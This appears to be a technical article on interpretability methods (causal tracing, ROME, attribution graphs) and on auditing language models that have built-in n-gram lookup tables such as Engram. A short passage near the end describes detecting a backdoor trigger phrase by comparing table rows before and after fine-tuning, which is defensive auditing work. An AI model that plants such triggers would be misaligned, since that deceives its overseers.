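Researchers trying to locate facts in language models have similarly found that where information passes can differ from where the model stores it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer gives the right answer. The third run repeats the noise but restores one internal vector to its value from the first run.

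Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about the subject.

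The method corrupts the embeddings and then looks for the answer in later layers, so it can't attribute any of the result to the embedding table. As with any patch, a vector restored at layer 15 already reflects the clean embeddings and the layers before it.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the MLPs matter. When the researchers restored an early vector but held the later MLP outputs at their noisy values, the early vector lost its effect, so the information had to pass through the MLPs. But the early vector would also lose its effect in the network that Ravfogel and colleagues constructed, where the embedding row holds every answer and the MLP only selects the right one.

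The method is also sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than the original study used. They recommend using corrupted prompts instead of noise.

Meng and colleagues supported their conclusion by editing the model. Their method, ROME, changes the output matrix of one MLP so that the key for a subject retrieves a new value, such as one that places the Space Needle in Paris. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the researchers had found where the model stores the facts.

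In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works best in the layers where tracing locates it. They traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and many seemed to be outside the layers that researchers usually edit. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

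Part of the reason may be that there was little variation to explain, since edits achieved over 96% of the possible improvement in every layer tested except the last. But the result also held for other editing methods and measures of success, for a second model and for a second set of facts. The experimenters also designed an editing task to resemble tracing, with noise added to the subject's embeddings. In that task, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

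Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store the same fact, and that editing one layer can override what the others supply. Tracing shows which vectors carry the information and editing shows where a change can alter the answer, but neither shows where training stored the fact.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) later found that many factual traces lack the pattern that the original account relied on. It also found that ROME's edits did much worse when tested on symmetric or synonymous versions of the edited fact, and concluded that the edits change only the association between particular tokens. Overwriting one entry in a lookup table would have this effect, though a poor edit to a more general mechanism might look similar.

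Newer studies of factual recall still tend to leave out the embedding. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) traced facts through 40 training checkpoints of OLMo-7B and its final version. It sorted attention heads and MLPs by whether they contributed to text in general, to particular relations or to particular facts. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, and heads that served particular facts changed roles most often. But the embedding rows also changed during training and were not among the components sorted, so the study can't show how many heads changed roles because their input had changed.

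### Embeddings in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, do include the embeddings. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a separate network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate a model's MLPs using sparse features. For a given prompt, the graph has nodes for the active features, the token embeddings, the possible output tokens, and the errors that the transcoder makes. An edge shows how much one node directly adds to another. From a token's embedding row $e$ to a feature, it is

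$$e^\top J v,$$

where $v$ is the direction that the feature reads. $J$ describes how attention and the residual stream carry the row to that feature, with the attention weights and the normalisation fixed at their values for this prompt.

Embedding nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. An edge can run directly from an embedding to an output token, and the graph shows its contribution in the same units as the features' contributions. If the embedding row for "Barack" directly raises the score for "Obama", an auditor can see by how much.

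Some features in the graphs also behave like table entries. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Other features estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. In a smaller model's graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a feature in layer 1 already responded to the full name.

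An attribution graph treats each embedding row as given. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool for making these graphs. A user who clicks on a feature sees the texts that activate it most, but embedding nodes have no such display. The edges show only what a row does on the current prompt, so the user can't tell from them what else the row contains.

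An edge also shows only the product of the row and the direction the feature reads, so it can't show whether the row or the direction holds the table. In the altered network A, the row for 2 contains the code for the answer 4, and one neuron copies it. Network B could be rebuilt so that the row only identifies the token, and one neuron responds to both 2 and 9. The two graphs would be identical for every input, with an edge of 1 from the token to the neuron and another from the neuron to the answer.

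The graph's main quality score, the replacement score, doesn't help here. It measures the share of influence on the output that traces back to embeddings instead of error nodes (0.61 in one example graph), so a path that starts at an embedding counts as fully explained. If the embedding row contained the finished answer, the graph could score perfectly without explaining how the answer got there.

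A cross-layer feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers, so a short path is not evidence of a lookup. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the path had seven Copenhagen features when each layer had a separate transcoder. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in layer 1. For a similar reason, features in early layers may not match the steps in the underlying model.

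Fixing the attention weights also hides how embeddings affect which positions attention heads attend to. In the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that heads attended to that position because "Aunt" came before it. Zhong and Andreas's retrieval model would be an extreme case, since its trained embedding rows work largely by steering random attention heads to the right positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

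### Bringing the tables into the search

An experimenter can make each token's embedding a separate node, with an edge to every head, every MLP and the output. The edge to the output is the direct path. Path patching can then test each edge by changing what one component receives from another while leaving the sender's other effects alone. In the "Nobel Peace" example, Heimersheim and Nanda show that path patching could reveal whether the row for "Peace" matters to the attention head, to the neuron or to both, which patching the whole row can't do.

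Comparing two prompts cannot isolate what the unembedding stores, because both prompts use the same unembedding weights. To test it, the experimenter has to change those weights or compare the scores with a baseline.

The search should also use more than one set of contrasting prompts. At least one set should change the last token, because the direct path from that token to the output cancels when both prompts share it. Another set should change only the token whose row might hold the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow changes to explore what each component tracks, and a wide range of prompts to confirm a finished circuit.

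The choice of contrast can change which circuit a search finds. In two tiny transformers built to carry out known algorithms, ACDC did poorly with corrupted inputs but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced values with zeros. Mueller and colleagues point out that the contrast largely defines the task. For example, if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the search looks for whatever makes the model score the right name higher than a random name, which is an easier task than producing the right name.

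Averages can reveal contributions that cancel between two prompts. The experimenter replaces one table's contribution at a time and reports the result next to the score with the tables intact:

| Replacement | What a large change suggests |
|---|---|
| The direct path's scores, replaced by their average over unrelated prompts | The last token's row favours the answer by itself |
| A token's row on its edges to later layers, replaced by the average row for similar tokens | Later layers read something specific to that token from the table |
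| The first MLP's output, replaced by its average over many tokens | The first MLP supplies something specific to the token or its context |
| The final scores, minus those for the average final vector | The unembedding favours the answer whatever the prompt |

For early MLPs, averages kept separate for each token can then test whether a table could do the same job, as described earlier.

In the Louvre example, suppose the direct path favours neither city on average. Replacing its contribution with this average reduces the lead for "Paris" from 5 to 3. If the experimenter keeps the original values of $m(N)$ and $m(\varnothing)$, faithfulness falls from 100% to 78%. Recalculating both with the same replacement would return it to 100%, because the table's contribution would cancel again. Reports should therefore include the raw difference in scores as well as the ratio.

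Replacing every embedding row with the same average is much less useful. It removes the input, so any model that depends on its prompt will fail, wherever it stores the answer. Even the narrower replacements can produce vectors that never occur in normal use, which may account for some of the drop in performance. If the circuit still works after a replacement, we can conclude more firmly that it didn't need the removed information on those prompts.

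## Auditing models with built-in lookup tables

Some developers now build large lookup tables into their models on purpose, because a table lets a model store more with almost no extra computation per token. The tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from September 2026, have 196.6 billion parameters, but each token reads only 48 rows of 256 numbers, or about 12,000 numbers (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026, *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*).

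Many large models already save computation with a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. The model must compute a token's vector at a layer before it can choose the token's experts there. With a lookup table, the choice of rows can depend on the tokens alone, so a program can fetch the rows in advance from ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper than the memory on a graphics processor. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) attached a 100-billion-parameter table to an 8-billion-parameter model in this way, and the model ran only 2.8% slower.

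A table parameter helps a model less than an ordinary parameter does, though. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026) tested Chorus, a design with tables for pairs and triples of tokens, on small models trained on old Polish texts. Adding tables about as large as the rest of the model let the smallest model, with 16 million parameters, match an ordinary model 1.34 times its size. For the largest model, with 349 million parameters, the figure was only 1.16. Each table parameter therefore replaced 0.31 ordinary parameters in the smallest model and 0.14 in the largest.

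### How Engram finds and adds an entry

Engram, which Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced in January 2026, stores vectors for runs of two and three tokens. It goes through five steps at each position:

1. It merges equivalent tokens. A tokenizer often has separate tokens for "Apple" and "apple", and Engram gives them one identifier by lowercasing and standardising the text. This shrank a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. Lowercasing would also merge some different words, such as "US" and "us".
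2. It takes the last two identifiers and the last three, and turns each run into row numbers with hash functions. A hash function is a fixed formula that maps a huge number of possible keys onto a limited number of rows. Engram uses eight for each length of run, each with its own table, because two runs that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the others.
3. It fetches the rows and joins them into one vector, $e$.
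4. It scales the result according to the context.
5. It adds the scaled result to the residual stream, just before the layer's attention.

The fourth step is necessary because the fetched vector is the same wherever the run occurs. The pair "of Wales" has the same rows in "Princess of Wales" and in "the coast of Wales". Engram therefore computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1, from the fetched vector and the residual stream $h$ at that position:

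$$\alpha = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\text{RMSNorm}(h)^\top\, \text{RMSNorm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the width of the stream, $W_K$ is a trained matrix, and RMSNorm divides a vector by the typical size of its coordinates. Engram multiplies the gate by $W_V e$, where $W_V$ is another trained matrix.

Without RMSNorm's learned gains, the fraction equals $\sqrt{d}$ times the cosine similarity of the two vectors. In a model of width 2,560, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, and −0.05 gives 0.07. A perpendicular vector, which has nothing to do with the context, gives 0.5, so a half-open gate doesn't show that the model has found a relevant entry.

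Before the final addition, a short convolution mixes in the gated results from three, six and nine positions earlier. Engram's output at one position can therefore reflect lookups covering the last twelve tokens, although each key contains at most three tokens.

### What the tables do in a trained model

Cheng and colleagues compared two 30-layer models with 26.7 billion parameters each. One was an ordinary mixture of experts, and the other had fewer experts and 5.7 billion parameters of Engram tables, which fed into layers 2 and 15. The model with tables scored higher on every benchmark they reported. The gain was 5.0 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but only 1.9 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

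Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the early layers, which no longer have to assemble names and phrases. In an example from earlier work, an ordinary model needs about six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales". Two measurements fit this account. With the logit lens, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final ones in the model with tables. When the researchers compared which inputs each layer represents as similar, layer 5 of the model with tables most resembled about layer 12 of the ordinary model. They conclude that the tables make the network effectively deeper.

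Neither measurement is conclusive. Pairs and triples of tokens predict the next token fairly well, so the early predictions could also improve because the tables write likely next tokens directly into the residual stream. The comparison of layers used only the last tokens of named entities, where a table of phrases should help most, so the shift of seven layers may be smaller elsewhere.

Cheng and colleagues then switched off the tables' output in the trained model. The model kept only 29–44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks, with TriviaQA the lowest, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They caution that the model had never run without its tables during training, which could add noise on tasks that mix several abilities. They therefore concentrated on factual recall and reading comprehension, the most and least affected kinds of task.

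With its tables switched off, the model keeps 29% of its TriviaQA score, which leaves it at about 15%, while the ordinary model, which never had tables, scored 48.8%. The drop shows how much the model relies on its tables, but it overstates how much knowledge they added, because training without tables stores most of the same facts elsewhere.

Cheng and colleagues call the tables the primary store of the model's knowledge. The result would also make sense if the tables mainly identified who or what a phrase refers to, and later layers stored the facts. Removing the tables would then leave the facts in place, but the later layers would lack the identity they need to find them. A probe on the fetched rows could help distinguish the two explanations. If a linear map can predict the sport of held-out athletes from the rows for their names, and not just from the separate tokens, the rows contain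 more than an identity.

### How other designs differ

| Design | What selects the entry | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer embeddings (Gemma) | The current token | A learned vector for each layer |
| Engram and Qwen's n-gram embeddings | A hash of the last few tokens | Learned vectors |
| COUNT | The last few tokens | Frequent next tokens and their scores |
| Memory layers | A search among learned keys | Learned vectors |

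Google's Gemma 3n models, released in 2025, use per-layer embeddings. Each layer has its own table with a short vector for every token in the vocabulary. Only the current token determines which entry is used, so the layers still have to combine the parts of a name that spans several tokens.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses hashed runs of tokens and a gate much like Engram's, but has only one such layer, at layer 2. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports results that differ from those of Cheng and colleagues. In Engram's tests, a single table worked best at layer 2 and less well in deeper layers. In Qwen's, tables at layers 1, 2 and 25 all gave a loss of 1.541, compared with 1.585 without a table. Merging equivalent tokens was one of the three most valuable parts of Engram but gave Qwen no consistent benefit. When the Qwen team removed experts to make room for tables, the benchmarks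 showed no clear improvement. An auditor who knows one model's design therefore can't assume that another's tables are in the same place or use the same keys.

The Qwen team also found that a larger table can improve text prediction without improving every ability. As the table grew from 20 to 200 times the size of the vocabulary, the loss fell steadily from 1.553 to 1.526. Scores rose from 71.8 to 74.9 on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test, but fell from 37.4 to 35.3 on a set of competition maths problems.

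COUNT fills its tables by counting instead of training. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, recorded which tokens most often follow each short run of tokens in a large collection of text. The model looks up the current run and adds a weighted sum of unembedding rows to its input:

$$f = \sum_t S(t \mid \text{run})\, w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the unembedding row of token $t$ and $S$ is usually the share of the time that $t$ follows the run. (The full method averages over runs of different lengths.) If "Nobel Peace" continues with "Prize" 90% of the time and "Center" 5% of the time, then $f$ is $0.9\,w_{\text{Prize}} + 0.05\,w_{\text{Center}}$. The logit lens at layer 0 should therefore rank "Prize" highly before any layer has acted.

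In a memory layer, the address depends on the context. The layer computes a query from the residual stream, compares it with learned keys, and returns the entries whose keys match best. An auditor can't tell from the tokens alone which entries the model will use. The same is true of Lngram, a variant of Engram that Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) developed partly to avoid hashing. Lngram converts the residual stream into a few discrete symbols and uses runs of those symbols as keys.

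### Which released models contain such tables

By December 2026, at least three released models had n-gram tables, in addition to the Gemma models with per-layer embeddings. Han and colleagues studied all three:

| Model | Table parameters | Rows | Rows read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 196.6 billion | 768 million | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51.2 billion | 320 million | 16 |
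| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 31.4 billion | 122.7 million | 12 |

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer network with Engram lookup tables in two of its layers. LongCat instead adds its table entries to the token's embedding row at the input. Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish their architectures, so outsiders generally can't tell whether those models have tables.

A model's advertised size may leave out its lookup tables. The Qwen team describes a model with 125 billion parameters and an "additional" 51 billion in tables. A copy of DeepSeek's model card, AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, lists 552 billion parameters for the main network and 196 billion for Engram. An auditor should count all the parameters in the weight files and account for any difference from the advertised figure.

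### Listing the tables and recording what they add

Adding up a model's weights can miss an n-gram memory. *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives finished models such a memory without adding any weights, so only the code that runs the model would reveal it. That code averages the ordinary embedding rows of the last few tokens and adds the average to the residual stream in a few layers, in proportion to the similarity between the two vectors. This raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 points in six models.

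The auditor also needs to know which version of a table the model is using. In COUNT, the operator can replace the table without changing any learned weight. An operator may also compress a table to save memory. Han and colleagues reduced DeepSeek's tables from 203 GB to 51 GB, and the score on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, fell only from 44.2 to 43.7. Individual answers can still change. In the Qwen model, compression was more likely to turn correct answers into wrong ones for obscure subjects than for popular ones.

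A model can also use the same table in many places. Chorus adds entries from its table to the input embedding and again to the values that attention copies in every second layer. An auditor who removed the entries only at the input would leave them in the attention values.

A simple calculation can reveal a missed component. If a table adds $c_k$ in layer $k$, the usual sum of the embedding and the layers' outputs becomes

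$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k + c_k).$$

If the recorded attention and MLP outputs don't add up to the final vector, something else is writing to the residual stream. This check won't detect tables that enter through attention, as in Chorus, because their contribution is already part of $a_k$. It is also more complicated in the Engram and Qwen models, which split the residual stream into four parallel branches, so the auditor has to use the model's own weights for reading from and writing to each branch.

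The fetched rows, the gated result and the vector that enters the residual stream are all worth recording for each table. In Engram, the fetched rows depend only on the last two or three tokens, the gate depends on the wider context, and the convolution brings in earlier lookups. These effects are hard to separate if the auditor records only the final vector.

### How standard tools can miss a table

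A circuit search limited to attention heads and MLPs doesn't test the embedding matrix or a lookup table like Engram's, so both stay active throughout the search. Attribution graphs include the embeddings, but they would miss such a table unless their developers added nodes for its entries.

N-gram tables can also change what a familiar test prompt measures. If the tokenizer has a single token for "Louvre", the last three tokens of "The Louvre is in" are "Louvre is in". One table entry could therefore contain "Paris", and the model could complete the prompt without attention moving any information from the position of "Louvre". To test recall through the layers, the experimenter should put more words between the subject and the answer.

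Probes need an extra baseline when a model has a built-in lookup table. If the table's output enters the model at layer 2, a probe's accuracy may jump there, and an auditor who didn't know about the table would attribute the jump to that layer's attention or MLP. Training the same probe on the rows fetched from the table would show how much of the jump the table can explain.

If the table enters at the input, even a high probe score at layer 0 means something different than it does in an ordinary model. For example, if a table of pairs has an entry for "not terrible", a probe at layer 0 could succeed on Leung's negation task, where the same kind of probe scored at chance in an ordinary model.

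### Switching a table off

Han and colleagues made every lookup return zero in the three released models. The table shows each score before and after this change. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into a search engine, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and HumanEval contains programming tasks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Qwen | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 44.2 → 20.9 | 36.3 → 26.6 | 26.6 → 11.8 |
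| Natural Questions | 43.2 → 30.4 | 42.4 → 37.6 | 26.2 → 10.4 |
| MMLU | 88.2 → 82.2 | 86.8 → 85.9 | 80.8 → 28.5 |
| GSM8K | 96.4 → 95.8 | 87.6 → 83.0 | 90.8 → 13.0 |
| HumanEval | 97.6 → 90.2 | 95.7 → 94.5 | 68.9 → 9.1 |

Without its lookup tables, DeepSeek lost more than half its score on PopQA but almost nothing on school maths. The maths result shows that removing the tables didn't break the model as a whole, which makes it more likely that the model needs them specifically to recall facts.

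With its table entries removed, LongCat lost nearly all its performance, and its MMLU score fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. This is probably due more to how LongCat connects its tables than to what they contain, so it doesn't show that the tables store the ability to do maths. LongCat adds the entries directly to the input and then rescales the sum, so removing them changes the vector that every layer receives. The other two models add their entries later and through a gate.

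A narrower intervention is easier to interpret. The auditor can replace the table entry only at the subject's name, using the average of many entries or the entry for a similar name instead of zero. If the model then gets that subject wrong but still answers questions about other people in the same prompt correctly, general damage to the model probably didn't cause the error.

When an audit tests the n-gram entries, the replacement should also leave the rest of the added module in place. Chorus includes gates, projections and a single-token table as well as its n-gram tables. In a model with 47 million parameters, these other parts alone supplied about a quarter of the improvement in loss when Kocur tuned the learning rates, and about half at an untuned rate. Switching off the whole module would wrongly credit their share to the n-gram entries.

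### Reading the gates

Cheng and colleagues plotted Engram's gates on example sentences. As expected from the design, the gates opened widely at the ends of names and stock phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". But the model has eight gates per token, one for each of four branches in each of two layers, and the plots show only the ones that best matched recognisable phrases. Cheng and colleagues noted that not every branch had an interpretable pattern.

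An auditor should examine all the gates and multiply each by the vector it scales, because a gate of 0.3 on a long vector can contribute more than a gate of 0.9 on a short one. Even a large contribution may not affect the answer, so the auditor still has to change it and see whether the output changes.

### Checking for hash collisions

When two runs of tokens share a row, they have a hash collision. Magnusson and colleagues give the formula that LongCat uses. For a pair of tokens, it is

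$$\text{row} = (x_t + V x_{t-1}) \bmod M,$$

where $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ are the numbers of the current and previous tokens, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $M$ is the number of rows.

With only ten tokens, numbered 0 to 9, each pair of tokens can be read as a two-digit number. In a table with 7 rows, the pairs 34 and 41 collide because both leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. They don't collide in a second table with 9 rows, where the remainders are 7 and 5. The pairs 34 and 97 collide in both tables because they differ by 63, a multiple of both 7 and 9.

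Collisions are unavoidable in real models. LongCat has 12 tables with about 10 million rows each. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairs, or nearly 1,000 per row, though most of these pairs never occur in text. There are 100,000 times as many possible three-token sequences per row.

A single row is poor evidence about a particular phrase, because the hash functions can assign several runs of tokens to the same row. Training adjusts a row for every run that uses it, so a row that a rare name shares with a common phrase probably reflects mostly the common phrase. Before attributing a row to a name, the auditor should apply the hash functions to a large sample of text and list the other runs that use that row.

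The separate hash functions also help an auditor distinguish a trigger phrase from one that collides with it. The auditor can compare a model's tables before and after fine-tuning, as with ordinary embedding rows. If a trigger phrase of two or three tokens occurred in the fine-tuning data, all eight of its rows in an Engram layer should have changed. A phrase that collides with the trigger will usually share only one of those rows. The auditor still needs harmless fine-tuned models for comparison.

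### Comparing layers across models

An auditor who has studied ordinary models might decide that an answer readable before layer 8 is probably recalled and a later one is probably computed. In a model with tables, the same computation might finish several layers earlier, so the auditor would mistake it for recall. The resemblance between layers 5 and 12 in the Engram experiment shows how large the shift can be.

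Subtracting seven from every layer number wouldn't solve the problem, because Cheng and colleagues measured that shift for named entities in one pair of models, and it may differ for other text. Layer numbering can also differ between papers. Cheng and colleagues put their tables in layers 2 and 15, while Han and colleagues place DeepSeek's tables in layers 1 and 14, which would be the second and fifteenth layers if that numbering starts at zero.

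Comparing layers by what they contain is safer. The auditor can find the first layer at which a probe does better than it does on the fetched rows alone, or the first at which changing the stream changes the answer. These layers can be compared across architectures, although they don't guarantee that two models work the same way.

### Reading and editing the entries

A table with addresses that depend only on the tokens is easier to inspect than an ordinary MLP. An auditor can calculate which rows belong to "Louvre is in" without running the model or searching through its layers. Multiplying the fetched vector by $W_V$ and then by the unembedding ranks tokens by how strongly the entry directly favours them. "Paris" at the top would be good evidence of a stored answer, once the auditor has ruled out collisions. Its absence would be weaker evidence against a stored answer, because later layers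 may have to convert the entry first.

Each entry in COUNT is a list of next tokens with scores, so it can be read without decoding. Magnusson and colleagues point out that someone can correct the model's stored predictions by editing this list. They also mixed tables from mathematics, biomedicine and law into the general table at a ratio of one to three, without further training. Loss fell on tasks in all three fields, but accuracy improved less consistently, particularly in biomedicine.

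Editing an entry doesn't necessarily remove a fact from the model. A new entry for "Louvre is in" would have no direct effect on "Where can I see the Louvre?", which uses other keys. The layers may also store the fact. The edit would also affect any other run of tokens that shares the rows. An auditor should test an edit on paraphrases, on the colliding runs and on unrelated text.

With memory layers and Lngram, the auditor can't calculate in advance which entries a phrase will use. The auditor has to run the model on many prompts and record the addresses, and a prompt outside the sample could still use an entry the auditor has never seen.
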